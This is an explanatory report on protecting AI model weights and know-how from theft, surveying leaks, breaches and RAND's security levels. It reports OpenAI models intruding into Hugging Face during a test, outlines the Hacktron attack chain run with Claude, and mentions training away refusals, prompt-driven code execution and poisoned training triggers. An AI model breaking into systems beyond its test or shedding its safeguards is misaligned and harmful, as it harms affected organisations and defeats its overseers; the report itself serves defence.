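# Protecting AI models from theft and tracing misused AI-generated material

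## What can be taken from an AI developer, and by what routes

AI model security means protecting trained AI models, and the knowledge and data behind them, from theft and copying. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend large sums training models and recover the money by selling access, so they have a commercial reason to guard the models. Governments also have an interest in protecting them, because a model that writes good software or explains biology may also help someone break into computers or build a weapon.

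Content provenance is a related field concerned with finding the source of text, images, audio and video that models produce. This matters most after somebody has used the material to deceive or harm. The same companies work on provenance and on protecting models from theft, and some of the techniques overlap.

### The assets

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the fixed plan of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers used in it. There are often hundreds of billions of weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model answers well. Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model. The weights most worth stealing are those of frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

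Developers also hold algorithmic insights, a term that *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses for new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Two examples, both now public, are the transformer, the architecture of most current language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer.

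Developers scrape much of their training data from the public web or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can often get the raw data without stealing it. The methods for cleaning and selecting that data are harder to get. Source code, the software that trains and runs the models, is worth stealing partly because it contains many of the engineers' insights.

The model's outputs, the answers that the developer sells, are also a target. Another developer can train a model on those answers and so acquire some of the ability that produced them.

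### Why the weights are the prize

The US research organisation RAND considered this whole list in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and concentrated on the weights, because they bring together everything that makes training hard: computing power, data and algorithmic improvements. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Such figures usually exclude earlier research. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model and said that this excluded earlier experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

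According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. An expert might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in a chip's memory, says that a competitor with the file can run the model, adapt it or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost.

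And it is a file. Its size is the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters, multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. At two bytes each, a common format, a model with a trillion parameters comes to

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

A portable drive holds that much. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could move it in about four and a half hours if nobody slowed or stopped the transfer.

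Real model files can be smaller than this calculation suggests. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes, but the sizes of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can be checked. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, found that Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took up 958.52 gigabytes, or slightly less than one byte per parameter. Its successor has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download as 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter. That is less than the calculated size, for a model with nearly three times as many parameters. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by storing each parameter less precisely, but the smaller file is also easier to steal.

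The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, which is a lot of data to move unnoticed, and RAND treats this size as an advantage for the defence. Hardly anyone inside a company needs to read the whole weights file. Staff and customers mostly need the model's answers, which a narrow interface can provide without exposing the weights.

An insight is too small to have this protection. A hundred words of plain text, which may be enough to convey an idea to a specialist, take up roughly 600 bytes, around three billion times less than the 2-terabyte file. Participants in the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an insight as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

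Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they are a single model that becomes outdated, whereas a stolen insight can improve every later model that its new owner trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so knowing enough secrets can greatly reduce the number of chips a developer needs. To use them, however, the thief must already have chips, data and capable engineers. A criminal gang could do little with a training recipe except sell it, whereas a state-backed laboratory with its own data centres might prefer the recipe to the model. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because other researchers find them independently.

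### Three routes out

An attacker can copy the file of model weights by breaking into a machine that holds it, or by bribing or pressuring someone who already has access. The attacker then moves the data out over the network or on a drive, a step called exfiltration. A developer can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, but the system must decrypt them to compute, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies that moment as the gap that traditional security leaves open.

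The computing also happens in many places. Training tends to run on purpose-built clusters whose set-up the developer controls tightly. Answering customers' requests is spread across rented chips and shared data centres, and *CloakLM* points out that the same weights are used for millions of requests. An intruder who finds the weights there can take time to steal them.

People and suppliers are another route, mainly for insights. A researcher may change employer, say too much in a conference talk, or work on a train with the screen in view. A cloud company that hosts a model can learn how its developer runs it at scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which an insight might leak, and the experts they consulted rated those that work through people and sloppy procedures as highly feasible for all attackers, from amateurs to the strongest states. Network monitoring is little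 help because no large file moves. Developers are left with limiting how many people know the whole of anything, which gets in the way of research, and relying on contracts and trade-secret law after a leak.

The third route is through the developer's API (application programming interface), and it requires no break-in. An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends a model questions and receives its answers. Developers sell this access, so a rival can open accounts like any other customer, ask a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when the owner of the first model has not agreed. A broader term, model extraction, covers any attempt to work out a model's parameters or behaviour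 from its answers to chosen questions.

A distilled model imitates the original but has its own weights, so catching someone who distills a model is a different job from catching someone who steals the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates the two, studying an attacker who wants the actual weights rather than one who learns from samples of the model's answers. Even perfect protection of the weight file would therefore leave this third route open. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the "secure weight module" they recommend, a proposed tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and let out only answers. The developer can make the answers less informative, for instance by withholding the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final reply, but customers pay for informative answers.

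In practice these routes overlap, because someone who copies the weights also learns something about the techniques that produced them. Outsiders can also gain some insights without stealing anything, by observing the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Once one company had sold such a model, other companies knew the idea was worth pursuing.

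### Why a stolen copy worries governments

While a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, filter dangerous requests and close accounts. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy running on the thief's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, adds that thieves would be free of the commercial, legal and reputational pressures that give companies a reason to act responsibly.

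The thief can also change the model. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help in making a weapon. That training is part of the weights, so anyone who holds them can train the refusals away. Gekker and colleagues report that researchers have done this with relatively few examples while the model kept its full abilities. They contrast this with tricking a model through a cleverly worded prompt, which may produce bad behaviour for a while but does not give anyone an unrestricted copy. The developer cannot recall or repair a copy once it has spread.

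The danger a theft adds depends on what anyone can already download. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models too, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. On that estimate, someone who steals a frontier model gains a lead of months over what is openly available. Gekker and colleagues describe a theft that could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", which is hard to reconcile with so short a lead unless the tests badly understate it. A few months could still matter a great deal if the newest model were the first one good enough to help with a particular kind of attack.

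### Generated material and its origin

People can misuse an AI system without stealing it. Bengio and colleagues describe well-documented cases of people using AI systems to make material for scams, fraud and blackmail, and sexual images of people who never consented. Acting on such material requires proof of where it came from. A company needs that proof to claim a text as its model's work, as does a platform to label synthetic video or a prosecutor to charge the person who made it. A convincing fake photograph by itself gives little evidence of its origin.

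Three tools recur in this work:

- A watermark is a hidden statistical or physical signal that someone places in a model or its output in order to recognise it later.
- A fingerprint is a trait of a model, natural or planted, that investigators use to test whether another model derives from it.
- A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that sets out how people or software made and edited it; C2PA is the best-known standard for such records.

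A watermark in text is typically a slight bias in the choice of words, and in a picture it is a faint pattern across the pixels. The watermark is part of the material itself, whereas a provenance record is attached to it and is easy to lose. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can forge or remove both. When neither is present, an investigator can use a detector, a program that guesses from the material alone whether a machine made it, but detectors have had limited success. Fingerprints matter as much for theft as for tracing material, because they can help show whether a rival's new model is a disguised copy of an old one.

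### The evidence and its weak points

The public record of incidents is unreliable because victims have reasons to keep quiet and skilled spies avoid detection. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day had leaked permanently. The two statements are compatible if a leak is not a theft, but neither is much evidence of how often theft happens.

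Expert estimates fill some of that gap. RAND interviewed 32 people, six of them government specialists in information security, and sorted attackers and defences into five levels each. For a few advanced attack methods, it had to rely on several experts' word that real cases existed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected yes-or-no ratings from 20 participants and converted them to a five-point scale. These are informed opinions from a small circle. Sella Nevo of RAND co-authored both studies and *AI Security Priorities*.

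Much of the remaining evidence comes from parties with something to gain. Three of the twelve people who wrote *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of that influence. Nobody does the same when a company reports that a rival copied from it and only the reporting company can see the logs. Gekker and colleagues find that auditors and regulators also still lack practical ways to check whether a developer complies with security standards. A court can force the parties to produce documents, but it decides only the dispute before it.

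Experiments can be inspected, but their weakness is scale. Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could compress stolen weights, and ran their main experiments on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 400 times the size of the larger one. They suggest that bigger models would compress even further, based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. Mathematical results about watermarks do not have this problem, but they hold only under their stated assumptions, which an attacker is free to violate. Field tests cover only the platforms and files tested.

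## Recorded leaks, breaches and thefts

The weights of two well-known language models leaked onto the public internet, one in 2023 and the other in 2024. Neither leak appears to have required a break-in. Intruders and packaging mistakes have since exposed source code, training data and staff discussions, and outsiders have used at least one unreleased model. No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights has been recorded so far.

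### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights, under a noncommercial licence, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted the files as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download files from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

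Meta sent takedown requests, but too many people already had copies. Within about another week, an independent programmer had published software that ran a compressed version of the smallest LLaMA on a MacBook. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed the risks of the release. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, so the leak probably did the company little lasting commercial harm.

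The second leak came in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models sold by the French company Mistral AI. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2, and said that the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. He did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the customer. Mistral's public response was mild, with Mensch commenting on the Hugging Face page to suggest that the uploader consider crediting the company.

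These two events fit RAND's count of "arguably two" leaked models. The qualifier suits Mistral's model, which was already out of date and derived from weights that Meta had published. Neither event is a confirmed theft, so Bengio and colleagues could report none. The person who leaked Mistral's model worked for a customer that had it legitimately. Nobody has confirmed who posted LLaMA, but Meta was sending the files to outside researchers, so the poster did not need to break in.

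Better network security would not have stopped either leak, because the developer had already chosen to share the files with outsiders. Distributing fewer copies might have stopped them, and marking each copy differently might at least have helped the developer identify who leaked it.

### Partial models at Fireworks AI

A breach at Fireworks AI in October 2026 came closer to a theft of weights. The US company, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. It started notifying customers the next day. In its first notice, the company reported no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets, according to the Chinese-language news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026).

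On 9 November, Fireworks revised its account, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Secrets here are the digital keys that let one program log in to another. 林 describes the incomplete models as model weights.

Criminals probably gained access to some weights, but it is not known whose they were. It is also unclear what "incomplete" means. It could describe part of a file, or a model whose training had not finished. At least one large Fireworks customer, the workplace software company Notion, used the service to run open-weight models. If the affected customers were doing something similar, the intruders may have reached an adapted version of a model that anyone can download. That would be a loss to the customer, but much less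 serious than the theft of a frontier model.

The intruders may not have been after the weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. Fireworks described its breaches as part of a wider run of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Google's security teams had seen LLMjacking lead to more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. On 24 October intruders got into Fireworks again, this time through an outside cloud provider, and ran their own workload on its development machines. A financially motivated group like this is after computing power and logins, and may take a partial model in the process.

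Fireworks' customers then had breaches of their own to explain. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, a security engineer's account, follows three of them:

- Uber said that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier. Uber's alerts never went off.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records showing how AI agents had worked through programming tasks. Some of those records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered software extension.
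- Notion said that the exposed data included conversations with its AI assistant. They came from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, by the figure in Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

Cursor's records matter most here because logs of an agent solving real programming problems are useful for training another agent. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted the data it held there. Fireworks has since replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and isolated the affected systems. These are ordinary security measures, and nothing reported about the breach suggests that the attackers needed a technique specific to AI.

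### Mercor's data and the Mythos intruders

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A supplier in that position learns what several competing developers want to train their models to do.

In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect programs to AI models. The attack affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which confirmed a breach. The hackers claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data. Captain Compliance's *AI's Dirty Secret Exposed*, a vendor's blog and not a strong source, breaks that down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity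 documents.

Most of that volume has nothing to do with how to train a model. The commercially sensitive part would be the instructions: what a customer asked the specialists to write, how they were to grade answers, and which examples the customer rejected. These documents could take up far less space than the video. Captain Compliance says only that people "believe" the stolen data included them, and neither Mercor nor its customers have published a list of what was taken.

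Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta's suspension is better evidence that something valuable was at risk, because a company does not lightly interrupt its supply of training data. People whose interviews and documents Mercor held also sued, and by late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

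Data from the Mercor breach soon helped members of an online forum gain access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but kept it from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had valid credentials. The group combined these credentials with details from the breach about Anthropic's past practices and guessed where the model was, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

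The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, so it almost certainly had access. The extent of that access is less certain. Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

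The intruders used Mythos without authorisation but did not steal it. They could send it questions and read the answers, but nothing suggests that they held its weights, and Anthropic could end their access by closing the account. Still, Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what people might do with its answers, and the group needed only a login to get those answers. The case also combined two leaks that look minor on their own, a contractor's credentials and some knowledge of how a company names or places its systems.

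### Source code and staff discussions

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's latest work. The intruder did not reach the core code, according to *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI’s Internal AI Discussions*, a 21CTO article relaying a New York Times report. OpenAI told its staff and board that spring but made no public announcement, and the public learned of the breach from the Times in July 2024. According to the Times, executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

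The harm from such a theft is hard to estimate. Engineers' discussion of a half-finished idea may give a rival the hint it lacks, or the idea may fail a week later. No one has publicly traced a later product to those conversations.

Anthropic accidentally caused its largest known code leak at the end of March 2026, when it released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, a program that lets the company's models work on software from a user's command line. Anthropic distributes Claude Code in a scrambled form that people can run but not easily read, but this version included a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code back to the original. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) credits security researcher Chaofan Shou with spotting the file on 31 March and announcing it on X.

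The file, just under 60 megabytes, let anyone reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that developers had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, the code-sharing site, by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. The company called the leak a packaging error and said that no customer data or credentials were involved. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that similar source files had exposed the tool's code in 2025. Days before the 2026 leak, Anthropic had also left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

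Readers of the code could see how Anthropic's software gives a model instructions, tools and tasks, along with features the company had not yet announced. Competitors can learn from the design, but they would still have to use it with a model of their own, because none of this gave them Claude's weights.

AI systems can now be intruders too. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

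That same summer, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, used Anthropic's Claude to get from a bug in image-handling software to a private OpenAI code repository in less than 72 hours. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes the steps. The bug let the researchers take over the server behind OpenAI's public discussion forum. A second flaw, in the system that lets people use one login for several services, then gave them access to the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. One was an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex, the company's coding assistant, to OpenAI's internal software. The researchers used that account to propose a harmless code change as proof of access.

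*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the researchers disclosed the problem to OpenAI, which fixed its part in about 14 hours and paid them $6,500. The maintainers of the affected code had fixed the original bug about a year earlier, but the forum software had not adopted the fix.

The repository held closely guarded techniques for making OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but not the weights, according to people interviewed by the Wall Street Journal, whose accounts 张 summarises in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*. That makes this more serious than most bug reports. The researchers read some files and stopped when they realised that they might be looking at sensitive material, but a hostile visitor would have had no reason to stop. OpenAI said its review had found only "limited reads". Because the weights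 were kept elsewhere, the one compromised employee account did not expose them as well.

Deutscher dates the break-in to 23 and 24 June, but 张 says it began on 23 July, about two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. That timing makes July more likely. The break-in became public in mid-September. By then, according to 张, the two incidents had led OpenAI to move a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work.

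Claude Opus 4.8 found the image bug but could not build a reliable attack. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which built one overnight. The researchers were professionals who knew where to look, so their success does not mean that a complete beginner could repeat it, but the new model made the hardest technical step routine for them.

### Thefts that stay hidden

RAND's interviewees said that most operations by the strongest states never become public. The cases above give some reason to believe them, because many came to light only when someone chose to disclose them. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted the files online for anyone to download. Shou and Hacktron's researchers published what they found, as security researchers usually do, and the Mythos group gave a journalist a demonstration. Fireworks disclosed its case to warn customers. Prosecutions of employees accused of taking secrets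 reveal a few more cases.

A state that copied a model for its own laboratories would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The developer might not notice it, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Victims' early statements are also weak evidence, even when honest. Fireworks first said it had detected no access to customers' models, then reported about a month later that there had been access, after outside investigators had looked. Anthropic's statement about Mythos and OpenAI's about its repository may both be right, but each is based on what the company could find in its own systems.

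LLaMA appeared on a public message board about a week after its release, and Mistral's model was posted directly to the world's busiest model-sharing site. If a hobbyist or an angry employee had obtained the weights of a leading closed model since then, copies would probably be circulating by now. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore some evidence against thefts of this kind. A competent intelligence service would not let copies circulate, so the public record is consistent with either no thefts by states or several.

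## Expert estimates of how weights could be stolen and what would stop it

Developers can learn little from public incidents, so when deciding how much security to buy, they have to rely partly on the judgement of people who have attacked or defended well-guarded systems. Researchers call the structured collection of such judgements expert elicitation, and RAND's 2024 study is the main example for model weights.

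Fourteen of its 32 interviewees held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Four more were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were the six government specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. More than half the panel therefore had experience inside frontier AI companies, but far fewer are likely to have seen how an intelligence service plans a theft.

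### How the experts scored attacks

RAND drew up a list of 38 "attack vectors", meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. A real operation would usually combine several. The list has nine categories, and one example from each gives an idea of the range:

- Running unauthorised code: an attacker exploits a flaw in software that the target has failed to update. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix came out.
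- Stealing logins: an employee types a password into a fake page. Criminals could rent a phishing service that also defeated two-step logins for $400 a month.
- Undermining the access-control system: an attacker forges the credentials that the system trusts. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for websites' identities, issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.
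- Going around the security system: an attacker finds a less protected copy. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick holding the airport's security plans in the street.
- Attacking the AI software: a specially worded prompt makes an AI application run harmful code. This happened to MathGPT, which turned users' questions into short programs.
- Reaching data that seems out of reach: researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room by measuring a computer's electrical emissions, using equipment that cost $3,000.
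- Physical access: thieves posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that recorded keystrokes at a Japanese bank's London office.
- Supply-chain attacks: hackers got into the US retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor.
- Human intelligence: a spy recruits, threatens or plants an employee.

RAND points out that a recruiter can lie about who they are. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down, without knowing that a foreign government is behind the request. The October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI exposed customers' partial models, and would count as a supply-chain attack for those customers.

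How feasible an attack is depends on who attempts it, so RAND defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that should stop most operations of that class.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
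| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with less money but real access | $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state support | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4 |
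| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with decades of state preparation | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The experts then scored each technique for each class from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't steal them. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only standard protections, roughly SL1. The scores therefore don't estimate the chance that somebody will steal a model from OpenAI or Google, which presumably have better security.

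RAND collected initial scores from experts, showed them its draft estimates and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are RAND's judgment of where opinion centred, not calculated averages. RAND overruled any expert who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

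The scores also helped determine which defences belong at each security level. A defence against a technique goes into the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1. Bribery scored 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 across the five attacker classes, so protection against it starts at SL3. Placing a trained agent in a job at the company scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so protection starts at SL4. Eight of the 38 techniques are a concern only with OC4 or OC5 attackers, and a company focused on criminals may never have considered them.

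This cut-off is generous to the defender. Suppose a technique has a 15% chance of working, which earns a score of 1. If ten attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80, or 80%.

Each of RAND's scores describes a single operation, and RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the overall risk. The cut-off was a starting point for the levels, which RAND adjusted in further rounds of consultation.

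### The five security levels

The levels are cumulative. SL1 consists of what a competent small company does anyway: using a standard cloud provider, requiring two-step logins, installing updates within weeks and logging who opens the weights. RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, the developer keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and regularly searches its network for stray copies. Staff log in with physical security keys, and an outside firm tests the defenses by trying to break in. Later measures depend most on keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, because a company cannot guard copies it does not know about. SL2 does not protect against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

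SL3 is meant to deal with them. The developer checks employees' backgrounds, screens those with access every six months and requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code. Even authorised researchers can no longer read the weights file directly, so RAND suggests three other ways for them to work. They can use a narrow interface that accepts text and returns answers. They can work freely in a sealed room with no network connection and no storage devices going in or out. Or they can run any code they like on the server under an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time.

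RAND's example of such a limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte model would take roughly 570 years. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief could first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, but removing the compressed copy would still take more than 140 years. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 such accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could remove the compressed copy in ten months. Together, the allowances total 600 gigabytes a year, far above the overall limit of 1% of the weights' size that RAND proposes in the same passage. A developer would therefore need to cap the total as well as each person's allowance.

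At SL4, security requirements start to dictate how the company works. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions. The weights sit on physically separate machines, whose hardware limits how fast data can leave, and staff can't bring phones near them. The developer also uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area, runs only approved code there and releases only the model's answer. In mid-2024, the confidential computing available for AI chips did not resist physical attack. RAND expected popular machine-learning software to fail a strict SL4 security review because it depends on so much outside code.

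At SL5, training and much of the research move to a network with no connection to the outside world. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. Customers still need to use the model, so RAND proposes keeping the copies that serve them inside devices much like the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues have since recommended. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It said that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national-security agencies.

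RAND calls for two independent defences at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each must hold even if all the others fail, to protect against attackers who know of flaws that nobody else has found.

### Where the experts agreed

The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers, ordinary digital attacks such as password theft, and SL1 and SL2. They also agreed that insiders are a serious danger, and overwhelmingly supported well-built basic infrastructure and confidential computing as defences.

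Experts disagreed about stronger attackers, and about physical, supply-chain and human methods that few academics study. They disagreed especially about side channels, which are unintended signals that a working computer gives off, such as heat, sound or radio emissions. Many consider it infeasible to steal a whole model this way because the signals carry so little data, but an attacker may need only the tiny key that decrypts the weights. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich conclude in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. Their study for the think tank IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Independent researchers struggle to check the hardware's defenses because chip designs are secret.

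The experts also disagreed about states' access to large numbers of "zero-days", software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Two such flaws might get an attacker through two layers of defence, but an attacker with 50 can waste some and still have enough to get through. RAND notes that China requires people who find flaws to tell the state before the software's maker, and that the United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. The number each government holds is classified, so an outside expert's score depends heavily on a guess.

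Most experts agreed that they did not know how feasible attacks specific to AI were. Their estimates of how hard it would be to work out a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

The experts also disagreed about defences. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run code under an egress limit and 20 to make copies. Egress limits provoked what RAND calls a heated debate, with some experts seeing them as extremely useful and nearly painless, and others as useless and crippling.

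Part of that dispute may be about where the limit is applied. At SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving the protected area each year should total no more than about 5% of the weights' size. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or around 500 words of plain text a second. A research group would rarely notice this limit, but a data centre answering millions of customers could not operate under it. RAND nevertheless allows the protected area to be anything from one device to a whole data centre.

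### How far to trust the panel

Expert elicitation is a good way to show that an attack is possible, because one documented case is enough and a group of specialists will remember more cases than any single security team. It is also an inexpensive way to find out which questions are unsettled.

The probabilities deserve less trust because nobody has a record of attempted weight thefts against which to check a score of 3 or 4. The experts may also agree because they have all read about the same incidents. RAND's own history of code-breaking shows that outside experts can be unaware of attacks others already know. Academics published a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by 1974 and the US National Security Agency already knew about it. A panel of outside cryptographers in 1980 could therefore have agreed, confidently and wrongly, that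 a cipher was safe. RAND accepts that its scores may be too low for this reason.

The weakest inference is that the listed measures would stop a given attacker, because no one has built an SL5 system and had a state attack it. The experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which contribute most to security, so a company that can afford only half of them gets little guidance on which to choose.

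A second panel reaching the same conclusion is somewhat reassuring, but these studies are less independent than they look. Brass Gershovich co-wrote the IAPS study and is also first author on RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

### Protecting what people know

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published that study, which applies the same framework to techniques and know-how. Of the 44 attack vectors it lists, 38 come from the weights study, some in altered form. Five of the six additions are surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, former employees, and conversations designed to draw out secrets. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model leaks information when given a trigger.

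A developer cannot confine ideas to a few servers, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their defence on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people, ideally none, know all of it. A planted employee would then learn about only one part of the training process.

Their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, tighten this step by step:

- ISL1 adds little to ordinary security beyond better detection of intruders and private AI systems for internal testing.
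- At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and departing staff go through a formal exit procedure.
- At ISL3 the company defines named compartments, each with a list of authorised people, and bans personal devices and removable drives from AI research.
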